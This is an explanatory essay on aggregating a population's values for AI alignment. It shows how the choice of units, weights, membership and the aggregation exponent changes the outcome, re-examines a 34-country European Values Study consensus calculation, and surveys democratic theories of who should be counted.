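# Whose values an AI system should aggregate: persons, nations, religious groups and the weights they are given

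## What it means to give an AI system the values of a population

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values. Humans disagree about values, so engineering alone cannot settle whose values to use. In one family of proposals, an AI system follows the values of a whole population. Researchers collect many people's values, often through a survey, and compute from them a single result for the system to act on. The tools come mostly from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many individual judgements into a collective one, as in an election.

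Anyone who aggregates a population's values for an AI system must first make several choices. The population might be everyone alive or only the customers of one company. The units counted might be persons, nations or religious groups, and some might carry more weight than others. These choices can reverse the result even if everyone's opinions stay the same. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that nobody can judge whether a system is aligned without asking for whom.

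### Why not let the designers choose?

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, made a much-cited case against letting a company's engineers simply write down the values they think right. He doubts that they could find the true moral theory, since the main candidates in Western philosophy all either have strongly counterintuitive implications or leave too much open. Even if they found it, they would have no reliable way of convincing everyone else. Gabriel draws here on what the political philosopher John Rawls called the "fact of reasonable pluralism": people hold reasonable but contrasting beliefs about how to live, and evidence and argument do not bring them together. A system that follows one moral doctrine therefore imposes it on people who reject it, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination.

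This worry grows with the number of people a system serves. A patient who dislikes one doctor's convictions can look for another doctor, but a single AI model may answer people in dozens of countries who disagree about many things. Its designers also have no special moral authority. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that AI programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone ...".

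Gabriel asks which way of choosing values is fair, rather than which values are true. He considers principles that people already share for different reasons (human rights are his main candidate), principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and social choice. He is not very enthusiastic about adding up preferences, because people's preferences are often inconsistent and impossibility theorems show that every rule for combining individual rankings breaks some condition that looks mild. Voting and public discussion appeal to him more, but he leaves open a large question about who should be represented: "is it individuals or states"?

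### How values get into a language model

A language model first learns to produce text by training on a huge body of writing, and developers then train it further to behave as they want. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) call reinforcement learning from human feedback arguably the most common approach to alignment. Usually, the model writes two answers to the same question and a human rater marks the better one. A second model learns from many of these choices to predict which answers raters prefer. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

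The other main method is to write a set of principles, which the developer uses in training alongside the ratings or in place of some of them. The developer may write the principles alone, but *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes efforts to have representative samples of society, or the communities the technology affects most, contribute to them.

Human ratings already involve aggregation. If 60 of 100 raters prefer a blunt answer and 40 a tactful one, a reward model trained on their ratings learns to score bluntness slightly higher. Further training then pushes the AI system toward the higher score, and the preference of the 40 can disappear from the finished product. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* warns of such majority effects within the pool of raters. Whoever recruits the raters also decides whose views can be included at all.

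Leaving recruitment to chance can produce worse results. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whichever Twitter users talked to it, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities. Baum calls this a "vote early and often" principle and thinks one vote per individual might have worked better.

### What goes into the calculation, and what comes out

A ranking of values, such as "safety first, then tradition", doesn't give enough information to act on, because people who rank the same value first may interpret it differently. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, give the example of respect at a funeral, which calls for black clothes in Western cultures and white in some Asian ones. They therefore start with the values that matter in a situation and the actions available. A person's or group's value system then consists of how they rank those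 values and how far they judge each action to promote or harm each value.

Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, give the example of four friends who must choose between a private car and car sharing. Each friend scores both options from 1 to 7 for power, tradition and safety, and gives the three values weights that add up to 1. The second friend likes the control that his own car gives him, so he scores it 6 for power and sharing 2. But he thinks he drives badly, and he is used to carpooling, so he scores his car 3 for both safety and tradition, and sharing 5 for both. He gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other two values 0.2 each. The weighted sum is 3.6 for the private car and 4.4 for sharing, so he should choose sharing.

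Aggregation means using a stated rule to compute one result from the value systems of many people or groups. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) formally defines it as a function that takes *n* value systems and returns one. The output is called the consensus value system, which is slightly misleading because it may be a system that nobody has agreed to or even holds.

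The example of the four friends shows why. The first friend gives the private car 7 on every value and sharing 1, and the fourth does the reverse. Averaging their marks makes every entry 4, which rates the two options as equally good in every respect, although both friends deny this. Abia and colleagues describe two people who both put security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control. The output will rank security first, possibly in a sense that neither of them accepts.

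Three more terms describe the inputs. Membership is the question of who is counted at all. A unit is whatever enters the calculation as one item, and Lera-Leri and colleagues allow for citizens, stakeholders, teammates, countries and even supra-national bodies. A weight is the number that fixes how much one unit's values pull on the result. In the simplest version of their rule, the computer takes each unit's distance from a proposed consensus, multiplies it by that unit's weight, adds up the products and looks for the proposal with the smallest total:

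total disagreement = w₁ × distance₁ + w₂ × distance₂ + … + wₙ × distanceₙ

Doubling a unit's weight doubles the cost of ignoring it. Their main international application takes European countries as the units.

### Baum's three decisions

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, sorts the choices behind any such calculation into standing, measurement and aggregation.

To have standing is to be a member of the population whose values the AI system is given. Baum's list of hard cases includes violent criminals, children, future generations, animals and AI systems themselves.

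Measurement is how one finds out what the members value. Baum imagines an environmentalist who also likes to drive fast. A self-driving car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that asks her how she ought to drive will save energy. Either method could arguably capture her "true" view. A review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses found annual discount rates from minus 6% (the future counts for more than the present) to infinity (it counts for nothing). Baum attributes much of this range to differences in how the researchers measured. A survey of values is one method among several, so its results depend partly on the choice to use a survey.

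Baum's scheme treats the choice of unit, the weight each unit gets, and the formula for combining their values as parts of aggregation. He points to the United States Senate, where each state has two seats whatever its population, so residents of small states get more representation per head. The formula can also fail to produce a collective ranking. For example, if one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

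Baum argues that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", because the open decisions concern how the AI would figure it out. Democracies face the same regress over who votes on who gets to vote. Women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum (a different author) and Slavkovik (2025) go further, arguing that when designers collect everyone's preferences, moral commitments remain in the AI system's design but move into the choice of procedure, often where outsiders have trouble seeing them.

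### Three countries and one question

In a hypothetical case, three countries have 80, 15 and 5 million inhabitants. Researchers ask everyone whether a doctor may help a terminally ill patient to die at the patient's request. In the largest country 50 million people answer yes, in the middle one 6 million, and in the smallest 1 million. Across all three countries, 57 million people answer yes and 43 million answer no.

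Religious groups span national borders. Of the 60 million people without a religion, 51 million answer yes, compared with only 6 million of the 40 million religious people. The religious people belong to two churches. In the larger church, 3 million of 30 million members answer yes, and in the smaller, 3 million of 10 million do.

Now suppose that the AI system adopts whichever answer has an average share above one half.

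| Units and weights | Share answering yes in each unit | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons, equal weight | – | 57% | Yes |
| Three countries, equal weight | 62.5%, 40%, 20% | 40.8% | No |
| Three countries, weight by population | 62.5%, 40%, 20% | 57% | Yes |
| Non-religious and religious, equal weight | 85%, 15% | 50% | Tie |
| Non-religious and two churches, equal weight | 85%, 10%, 30% | 41.7% | No |

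Each person's views are the same in every row. Averaging doesn't cause the problem either, because the five answers stay the same if each unit instead casts one vote, decided by its internal majority and multiplied by its weight.

Weighting nations by population gives the same result as counting persons, at least when the rule is an average. Weighting nations equally gives each inhabitant of the smallest country sixteen times the weight of an inhabitant of the largest. The two bottom rows are perhaps more troubling. The result is a deadlock if the religious are treated as one group and a no if they are treated as two churches, so whoever draws up the list of groups can decide the matter. Baum makes the same complaint about electoral districts, whose boundaries can determine who wins.

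Who is counted matters just as much. If the company sells its system only in the two smaller countries and counts only their inhabitants, 7 million out of 20 million answer yes, and the result of counting persons changes from yes to no.

### What people value and what is right

Even if someone settled all of this well and ran a flawless survey, it would only record what people believe. Gabriel raises this objection himself, drawing on the distinction between facts and values. He argues that no study of what people do or think can establish what they ought to do, because they could be mistaken. He adds that people in the past accepted many serious injustices, and that people today may be making similar errors. The 57% in the example is a fact about 100 million people, and a further premise is needed to conclude from it what doctors may do.

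How much the objection matters depends on why one wants to aggregate. Baum separates several reasons that people tend to confuse. Some people hope that a crowd is wiser than any individual. The objection is strong here, because the argument is circular unless the standard for "wiser" comes from outside the crowd. Others would rather not think about ethics and want to leave it to society. This fails for the simpler reason that the choices in the table are ethical choices and somebody has to make them.

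The remaining reason is the procedural one that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, whether or not the majority is right. A voter who loses a fair election can accept the result and still believe that the winners are wrong. Gabriel's own answer is also procedural. He treats alignment as a political problem of finding principles that people widely regard as fair, and does not try to settle which moral theory is true.

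Aggregation can be defended as a fair procedure, but then the choices of whom to include, what units to count and how to weight them must each be defended as fair, and the survey cannot supply that defence. Baum thinks this leaves the procedural argument weak, because designers who aggregate still impose some of their own views on others, though less than they otherwise would. That seems right, but the reduction is still worthwhile when the alternative is to let a handful of engineers choose the values.

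A fair procedure can also produce a terrible answer, so some proposals add fixed minimum standards that no aggregate may override. Even an acceptable answer can become outdated. Tomašev and colleagues simulated people who rely on personal AI assistants and found that strong alignment could hold people back from revising their values when circumstances changed, if the alignment did not adapt. The simulation rests on assumed rules of influence, so it shows only a possible danger. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that someone could also manipulate a society's aggregate values to bias the AI systems that follow them.

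Aggregating people's views also differs from holding an election. Gabriel distinguishes adding up views from asking people to vote on principles or deliberate about them, and he says the democratic route adds legitimacy because people have actively endorsed the outcome. A woman who tells a survey interviewer what she thinks of euthanasia has not voted on how a chatbot should talk about it. Researchers who feed her answer into a consensus value system can say that they took her view into account, but not that she agreed to the outcome.

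## How weights change the consensus of thirty-four European countries

*Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) uses real survey answers to compute a consensus value system for 34 European countries, first with equal weights and then with weights proportional to population. With some settings of the aggregation rule, changing only the weights changes the consensus from a preference for religiosity to a preference for permissiveness. Lera-Leri and colleagues extended the study in 2024 with more settings and a second case, which combines the values of residents of a Dutch municipality.

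The researchers say they are "far from aiming at providing realistic insights about European values" and only want to show how the method works on a simplified example. The 2022 paper prints the figures for all 34 countries, so anyone can redo the calculations, and some of the published results turn out to be less reliable than they look.

### What went into the calculation

The figures come from the European Values Study (EVS), a survey run in waves since 1981. The EVS's *Full release of the EVS2017 integrated datasets* lists 56,491 respondents for the 34-country version, or about 1,660 per country on average. The 34 countries include Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia but not Belgium, Greece or Ireland.

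Lera-Leri and colleagues used three of the survey's many questions. For one, respondents rated how important religion is in their lives, from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues, who reused the data in 2026, explain that people who answered 1 or 2 are counted as religious and the rest as not religious. The share of religious respondents in a country becomes that country's preference for "religiosity" over "permissiveness", where 0.5 means indifference. In Croatia the share is 61%, so Croatia gets 0.61 for religiosity and 0.39 for permissiveness.

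This is a big assumption, because the interviewers never asked Croatians to compare religiosity with permissiveness. The 0.61 measures how many people find religion important, not how strongly a country prefers it to something else.

The two remaining questions measure judgements of particular actions. Respondents rated how justifiable divorce is, from 1 to 10, and how much they agreed that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, from 1 to 5. The researchers rescaled the answers to run from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour) and averaged them separately for religious and non-religious people in each country. They used the religious average as the country's judgement of the action in the light of religiosity, and the non-religious average as its judgement in the light of permissiveness.

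Divorce, for example, scores 0.53 among religious Danes and −0.50 among religious Georgians. In the formal model, a positive score means that the action promotes the value, so divorce would promote religiosity in Denmark. It seems more likely that religious Danes don't object to divorce. The 2022 paper also labels the question about homosexual couples "adoption", although it is about how good they are as parents, not what the law should allow. The 2024 paper changed the label to "parenthood".

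### The rule and its exponent

Each country *i* has a score xᵢ and a weight wᵢ. The consensus is the number x that makes the following expression as small as possible:

[ Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − x|^p ]^(1/p)

The term |xᵢ − x| is the distance between a country's score and the consensus. Whoever runs the calculation must choose the exponent p, which is 1 or more. With p = 1 the expression is the sum of weighted distances, and higher exponents make large distances count for more. A computer finds the best x for the preference between the two values and does a separate calculation for the judgements, so the two can have different exponents.

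The value of p determines how a country's pull on the consensus depends on how far away the country is. If x moves slightly towards a country, that country's term in the sum shrinks at a rate proportional to its weight times the (p − 1)th power of its distance from x. This rate is the country's pull, and the consensus is the value of x at which the pulls from above and below balance.

If three countries have equal weights and preferences for religiosity of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, their consensus at p = 1 is the median, 0.3. The power is zero, so each country pulls with exactly its weight, whatever its distance. At 0.4, two countries pull down and one pulls up, so the consensus moves down to 0.3, where the total distance is 0.5 instead of 0.6. The consensus would stay at 0.3 even if the highest preference rose from 0.7 to 1.0.

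With p = 2, each country's pull is proportional to its distance from x. At x = 0.4, the two lower countries pull down with 0.2 and 0.1 and the upper one pulls up with 0.3, so the pulls balance at the ordinary mean. As p grows, the furthest countries dominate, and with p = infinity only the single largest distance matters. The best choice is then 0.45, the midpoint between 0.2 and 0.7, because both extremes are 0.25 away and any move would increase the distance to one of them.

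Tripling the weight of the most religious country raises the median from 0.3 to 0.7, because this country now outweighs the other two together. The mean rises less, from 0.4 to 0.52. The midpoint, which is the consensus at p = ∞, stays at 0.45 because a weight affects distance only through its p-th root. If one country has 100 times the weight of another, the rule in effect multiplies its distance by 100 at p = 1, by 10 at p = 2, by about 1.6 at p = 10, and by 1 at p = ∞.

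Doubling the third country's weight, instead of tripling it, produces a tie at p = 1. The third country's weight then equals the combined weight of the other two, so every number from 0.3 to 0.7 gives the same total. The European data contain a tie of this kind.

### The published results

Lera-Leri and colleagues report the following preferences for religiosity over permissiveness. A number above 0.5 means that the consensus ranks religiosity higher.

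| Exponent | Equal national weighting | Population weighting |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (median) | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| p = 2 (mean) | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| p = 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| p = infinity (midpoint of extremes) | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With equal weights, religiosity comes out ahead in every row. With population weights, permissiveness is ahead at p = 1 and p = 2, and religiosity takes over somewhere between 2 and 3. Lera-Leri and colleagues attribute the effect of the weights to large countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain, where the religious share lies between 36% and 38%. (Equal weights and population weights are not the only options, and some schemes, such as weighting by the square root of population, fall in between.)

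Changing the exponent affects the result more than changing the weights does. Different weights shift the preference by at most 0.060, while a different exponent shifts it by 0.076 with equal weights and by 0.136 with population weights.

A higher exponent favours religiosity because the most religious countries lie further from the middle of the scale than the most secular ones. In the country table, seven countries lie 0.3 or more above the middle, and none lies that far below it. Georgia, the most religious at 0.94, is 0.44 from the middle, while Czechia, the least religious at 0.22, is 0.28 from it. With equal weights, the two countries pull equally hard from the middle at p = 1, but Georgia pulls 1.6 times as hard at p = 2 and 2.5 times as hard at p = 3. The rule itself does not favour religion, and a higher exponent would shift the consensus the other way in data with a longer tail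 on the secular side.

### A tie that looks like a preference

With equal weights and p = 1, the consensus is given as 0.504, but every value from 0.48 to 0.51 is equally good. In the 2022 table, 17 countries lie below 0.5, the highest being Lithuania at 0.48, and 17 lie above, the lowest being Russia at 0.51. Moving the consensus within this range brings it closer to 17 countries and the same amount farther from the other 17. The range includes values on both sides of 0.5, the line between permissiveness and religiosity.

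The software had to return some number, and it returned 0.504. The usual convention takes the median of an even number of items to be the point halfway between the middle two, which here is 0.495, so permissiveness wins. Both papers call the preference for religiosity barely noticeable at this setting but still treat it as a preference, when the correct verdict is a tie.

Even the 17 to 17 count could easily change. If each country's respondents were a simple random sample of average size, a share near one half would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. The shares for Lithuania and Russia are both within that margin of one half. Adding one country would also break the tie, and the main integrated dataset in the survey's final release covers 36 countries, according to the European Values Study's *EVS 2017*.

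So the reversal at p = 1 is a change from a tie to permissiveness. The reversal is clearer at p = 2, where equal weights give 0.535 and population weights give 0.495. Averaging the 34 rounded numbers in the country table gives 0.534, which supports the equal-weight figure.

### Which setting counts heads?

In the population column, only the row for p = 2 shows what happens if every person counts equally, because weighting countries by population matches a count of persons only when the rule is an average. The 0.495 in that row means that about 49.5% of people are religious and 50.5% are not, so permissiveness wins by one percentage point, a margin that sampling error alone could explain. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2021 Dataset* specifies that the survey covers people aged 18 or older, but the weights are total populations, about 687 million people, so a country's adults carry extra weight for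 its children.

With p = 1, population weighting treats all inhabitants of a country as though they were at the national figure. Russia, the most populous country in the data, has 51% religious respondents and 49% non-religious ones. At the published consensus of 0.444, Russia's entire population weight pulls towards religiosity, because 0.51 is above 0.444 and the size of the gap doesn't matter. If each person were counted separately, the two groups would nearly cancel out.

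The two procedures can produce different winners. Suppose three countries of equal size have religious shares of 40%, 45% and 95%. Across all three, 60% of people are religious, but the median country's share is 45%. With p = 1, the consensus would therefore favour permissiveness, against the wishes of the majority.

If the units were persons from the start, each person would enter the calculation as 1 (religious) or 0 (not religious). With p = 1 the consensus would be 0, since slightly more than half of the people are at 0, and it would not reflect the 49.5% who are at 1. With p = infinity it would be exactly 0.5, whatever the shares, as long as there was at least one person of each kind. Only the mean would preserve the religious share, giving a consensus of 0.495.

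The Dutch case in the 2024 paper shows this with real people. The municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents to divide points among six options for its energy policy and to explain their choices. From the explanations of 795 residents, researchers estimated which of five values each person considered relevant (1) or irrelevant (0) to each option. The most common link, made by 45.2% of residents, was between the value "leadership" and the option that the municipality should take the lead. With p = 1, all 30 combinations of value and option came out as 0, because fewer than half of the residents made any one link. With p = infinity, all 30 came out as 0.5. With p = 2, each came out as the share of residents who made that link.

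### How the judgements of divorce and homosexual parents shift

Preferences between values are only one part of a value system. The 2024 paper gives these consensus judgements of the two actions, on the scale from −1 to 1:

| Weights and exponent | Homosexual parents, religious people | Homosexual parents, non-religious people | Divorce, religious people | Divorce, non-religious people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
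| Equal, p = 1 | −0.288 | −0.054 | 0.013 | 0.318 |
| Equal, p = 2 | −0.224 | −0.032 | 0.031 | 0.315 |
| Equal, p = 3 | −0.200 | −0.029 | 0.029 | 0.280 |
| Population, p = 1 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.123 | 0.503 |
| Population, p = 2 | −0.128 | 0.059 | 0.111 | 0.400 |
| Population, p = 3 | −0.154 | 0.015 | 0.080 | 0.364 |
| Either, p = infinity | −0.148 | −0.077 | 0.027 | 0.159 |

Divorce gets a positive score everywhere, so the weights only affect how positive the consensus is. If the researchers rescaled the answers linearly, the non-religious judgement at p = 1 is about 6.9 on the survey's ten-point scale with equal weights and about 7.8 with population weights.

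The judgement of homosexual parents is more sensitive to the weights and the exponent p. With equal weights, it is negative among both religious and non-religious people at every p. With population weights and p = 1, both scores are positive, though the religious score is barely above zero. Raising p to 2 makes the religious score clearly negative.

Neither paper gives the consensus to an AI system, but one simple way for a system to draw a conclusion from it would be to multiply each judgement by the consensus preference for the corresponding value and add the two products. With population weights and p = 1, this gives homosexual parents an overall score of 0.107. In the other six rows the score is negative, from −0.034 to −0.172. An assistant that took its attitude to gay parents from the sign of this score would be favourable in one row out of seven, although the survey answers are the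 same in every row.

Each entry in the population-weighted row for p = 1 is a weighted median. It normally equals the score of one particular country, which can differ from entry to entry. In the country table, the preference of 0.444 matches only Austria, whose rounded score is 0.44. The religious judgement of homosexual parents matches only Switzerland, and that of divorce only Italy. The non-religious judgement of homosexual parents matches only Portugal, and that of divorce matches Spain or Great Britain. Each part of this "European" value system, from the ranking of values to the four judgements, can be defended as the middle position on its own question, but no country in the data holds the combination.

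### Two countries decide at infinity

With p = infinity, the consensus preference for religiosity depends only on the lowest score, Czechia's 0.22, and the highest, Georgia's 0.94. Their midpoint is 0.58, which matches the published result. The other 32 countries could score anywhere between these two without changing it. For example, if Germany and France became as religious as Montenegro (0.87), the consensus would still be 0.58.

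For the judgements, the published formula minimises only the largest distance between any country's score and the consensus, across the whole set of judgements. The widest disagreement is over non-religious people's view of homosexual parents, where Azerbaijan scores −0.85 and Iceland 0.70. The midpoint, −0.075, is 0.775 away from both countries and close to the published consensus of −0.077. The consensus on each of the other three judgements can then take any value within 0.775 of every country's score.

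At this setting, the formula allows any non-religious judgement of divorce from −0.015 to 0.325, calculated from the rounded country scores. Both papers' figures fall within this range, which probably explains why the 2022 paper gives 0.234 and the 2024 paper gives 0.159 for the same countries and the same rule. The 2024 figure is close to the midpoint between Armenia and Sweden, the result one would reach by raising p step by step towards infinity. The religious judgement of divorce could be anything from −0.215 to 0.275, so the formula doesn't even determine whether religious Europeans accept divorce.

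### Is p = 1 utilitarian?

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 "utilitarian" and p = infinity "egalitarian", associating the first with maximum utility and the second with maximum fairness. The labels go back to *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles* (González-Pachón and Romero, 2016), which derives three ethical principles as special cases of minimising a single distance function. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave out the principle named after Marx because it often yields no solution.

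The names matter because the researchers want decision-makers to choose p by the ethical principle they favour. To classify the exponents between 1 and infinity, they find the one whose consensus is equally far from the results at those two extremes, and call lower exponents utilitarian and higher ones egalitarian. This dividing point depends on the data. With population weights, p = 2.5 counts as egalitarian for the judgements but slightly utilitarian for the preference between values. It is hard to see why the same exponent should stand for different ethical principles in two parts of one calculation.

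Utilitarianism in Bentham's tradition favours the outcome with the greatest total welfare. This implies p = 1 only if a country loses welfare in exact proportion to the distance between its score and the consensus. The survey contains no evidence for this assumption, and people may hardly notice a small gap but strongly mind a large one. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, total welfare is greatest at the mean, and p = 2 becomes the utilitarian setting. In the example with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the squared distances add up to 0.17 at the median and 0.14 at the mean. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues measure utility by squared distance in their 2026 reanalysis, which puts the supposedly utilitarian p = 1 at a disadvantage from the start.

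Another difficulty is that Bentham's theory adds up the welfare of individuals, whereas equal national weighting gives an Icelander far more influence than a German. The utilitarian label therefore hardly fits the equally weighted rows at any exponent. Population weighting comes closer, but it still replaces each person with a national figure. For example, the 22% of Czechs who find religion important are counted in the population weight that pulls the consensus towards the Czech figure of 0.22.

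Distance from a consensus may also have little to do with how an AI system affects people's lives. If an assistant treats gay parents as second-rate, a gay couple asking it for advice about their child could lose a great deal, while a distant opponent of such families gains almost nothing. A utilitarian would care about that difference, but the rule doesn't account for it, so calling the rule utilitarian is an overstatement.

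A better argument for p = 1 is that it makes exaggeration useless. Once survey results help determine how AI systems behave, governments or campaigners have a reason to push national scores towards the extremes. With p = 1, Georgia could report 1.00 instead of 0.94 without changing the consensus. With p = infinity, the same exaggeration would raise the consensus to 0.61, and if Czechia reported 0 instead of 0.22, the consensus would drop to 0.47, favouring permissiveness. This is a good reason to prefer a median, although it is unrelated to maximising welfare.

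### Is p = infinity egalitarian?

An egalitarian rule ought to make something equal, but the rule at p = infinity guarantees only that the largest distance between any country and the consensus is as small as it can be. Countries don't have equal influence, since two of them fix the preference between religiosity and permissiveness and the other 32 have no effect on it. They also don't end up equally close to the consensus. Georgia and Czechia are each 0.36 away from it, while Russia is 0.07 away.

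Lera-Leri and colleagues connect this to John Rawls, who held that social and economic inequalities should work to the benefit of the worst-off. But Rawls meant the people with the poorest prospects in life, whereas the "worst-off" country in the European calculation is the one with the most unusual score. Georgia qualifies because 94% of its respondents find religion important, which doesn't make Georgians disadvantaged.

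The rule does give outlying groups some protection. With population weights and p = 1, Georgia is 0.50 away from the consensus, so moving to p = infinity is a real improvement for Georgians. The 2024 paper also measures the trade-off in the Dutch case. When the calculation includes the residents' rankings of the five values, moving from p = 1 to p = infinity reduces the largest gap between any resident and the consensus from 3 places to 2, and raises the average gap by only 8%. However, the consensus at p = infinity stays within 2 places of every resident because it puts all five values level in third place, which means it no longer ranks them.

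Raising p also protects outlying opinions, regardless of who holds them or whom they concern. With population weights, the non-religious judgement of homosexual parents falls from 0.187 at p = 1 to −0.077 at p = infinity, because Azerbaijan's score is further from the centre than Iceland's. Homosexual people are a minority in all 34 countries but are not a unit in the calculation, and p = infinity worsens the judgement of them even though it is described as taking the minority's point of view.

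"Minority" here means a country with a distant score, and any country with a positive weight, however small, can be one. At infinity, a microstate with an extreme score would count for as much as Russia. Leaving it out, which is the same as giving it a weight of zero, would remove its influence.

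## Which people should be counted at all

Leaving a country out is a decision about who counts. Lera-Leri and colleagues used the 34 countries in one release of the European Values Study. Their method would have worked with any other list, so they never had to justify this one. A company that wants its AI system to follow a population's values has to specify which population. At least five have some claim: the system's users, the citizens of the state where the company deploys it, everyone its decisions affect, everyone subject to its rules, and all living people.

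Two imaginary products show how much the choice of whom to count matters. One is a medical chatbot that clinics in a single country use to answer patients' questions and decide how soon each patient sees a doctor. The other is a general-purpose model that people use worldwide.

Counting only users is the easiest option, since the company knows who they are and they have usually chosen the product. But users are often not the people with the most to lose. LaCroix gives the example of predictive policing systems that rely on biased arrest records. The police use the software, while the communities they patrol are the least able to get it corrected. Users also select themselves, so if a general model offends religious people and they stop using it, next year's survey of users will show fewer objections.

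The citizens of the state are a better group to count for the medical chatbot, because they vote on the laws that govern the clinics. But a foreigner who has lived in the country for twenty years may depend on the same clinics and have no vote. The general model has no single corresponding state, and counting only the citizens of the developer's home country would let Americans, for example, decide for Indians and Nigerians.

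### A vote cannot settle who may vote

The company could put the question to a vote, but it would first have to decide who takes part. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan argued in *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983) that democratic procedures cannot decide who belongs to the group, because they presuppose a group that is already defined.

In the earlier example of three countries with 80, 15 and 5 million inhabitants, suppose the company sells its system only in the two smaller ones. It asks their 20 million inhabitants whether the large country should have a say, and 15 million answer no. If it asks all 100 million people instead, and the 80 million in the large country answer yes, the large country gets its say. Each electorate votes to keep its own membership, and a further vote on which electorate was the right one would also require deciding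 who can vote.

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) that a democratic people must include all adult members of the association, except transients and people with severe mental incapacity. He rejected letting every group define itself, because a ruling party could then declare its own members to be the people and call the result a democracy. An AI company could likewise declare its engineers to be the people and count their votes accurately while excluding everyone else.

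That helps only if one knows what the association is. A state has members, but it's unclear whether a chatbot does. Dahl accepted that the criteria for a democratic process presuppose that the unit is rightful, so a membership rule has to be justified by something other than a vote.

### Everyone affected

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin argues that the group making a decision should include everyone whose interests the decision affects. He reasons that the inhabitants of one territory, or the members of one nation, should decide things together because their interests usually intertwine. If this is what justifies the boundary, then territory and nationality are only rough stand-ins for affected interests, and they leave out foreigners whom a decision affects just as much.

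Goodin argued that counting only the people a decision actually affects is circular, because whom it affects depends on what the group decides, and that depends on who is in the group. If a rich country votes on giving a tenth of its income to poor countries and rejects the idea, nothing changes abroad, even though people there had a great deal at stake. Goodin therefore counts everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, and he concludes that practically everybody should have a vote on practically everything.

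Goodin takes this conclusion as an argument for global democracy or, failing that, for limits on what smaller groups may do to outsiders, though many readers think it proves that the principle is absurd.

People everywhere have an interest in how freely the medical chatbot recommends antibiotics, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that cross borders. People abroad have almost no interest in how it schedules appointments. The principle of counting everyone affected is more manageable if it applies to one decision at a time, but then somebody has to draw up the list of decisions. For the general model, counting everyone is not absurd, because people who have never used it can still be affected. An illustrator can lose commissions to it, and a voter can read propaganda written with it.

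Being affected may also be the wrong test. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice affects all of them deeply, but none of them should have a vote on it. Defenders of the test can answer that some choices belong to one person by right and that the test applies only to other choices.

This answer depends on a prior theory of rights, and AI systems handle many cases where people disagree about what those rights are. A patient's parents may suffer terribly if a chatbot explains to her how to apply for assisted dying. Whether their suffering gives them any claim over the chatbot's answers depends on whether the decision is hers alone, and people disagree about that.

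### Everyone subject to the rules

Arash Abizadeh's *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) starts from coercion instead of interests. People are entitled to run their own lives. Coercing them infringes on this unless the coercion can be justified to them, which for a democrat means giving them a part in making the rules. A state coerces people through its laws, so everyone subject to a law should have a say in it. Abizadeh concludes that foreigners should have a say in border controls, since border guards use force against them too.

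David Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that keeping someone out of one country is different from forcing her to do something, because it closes one option and leaves others open. Abizadeh answered that a threat of physical force subjects a person to someone else's will, however many options remain.

The dispute matters for AI because most AI systems coerce nobody. Someone who dislikes a general model's opinions can stop using it, and is then about as subject to it as to a newspaper. On a strict reading, nobody is entitled to a say in an optional product. People do have a claim when they can't avoid the model, even if they never use it themselves. Examples are job applicants whom an employer screens with it and people whose benefits office uses it to assess claims.

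The medical chatbot is closer to a law. If a clinic requires patients to use it before seeing a doctor, every patient is subject to its rules, whether or not they are citizens.

The main objection is that this principle leaves out people whom a decision harms without ordering them to do anything, such as the foreigner with a resistant infection. A defender can reply that such people have a claim to protection or compensation, but not to a vote. That reply is reasonable for a single harm with a known remedy, but weaker for a general model, because its effects on outsiders are too varied to list in advance and compensate for individually.

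### Influence in proportion to stakes

Under either principle a person has a full say or none. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey propose instead that a person's power over a decision be proportional to her stake in it. They treat equal votes as the special case in which everyone has the same stake.

Suppose ten patients vote on a new rule for the chatbot. Seven would each gain 1 unit of welfare and three would each lose 4. If each patient has one vote, the rule passes 7 to 3, even though it lowers total welfare by 5. If votes are weighted by each patient's stake, the rule fails 12 to 7.

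The same holds for any choice between two options A and B. Let uᵢ be what person i gains from A compared with B, negative if she loses. She votes for A if uᵢ is positive, and her vote has the weight |uᵢ|. A wins if its supporters gain more in total than its opponents lose, that is, if Σuᵢ > 0. The weighted majority therefore always picks the option with more total welfare, provided that people vote in their own interest and somebody has measured their stakes correctly on a common scale.

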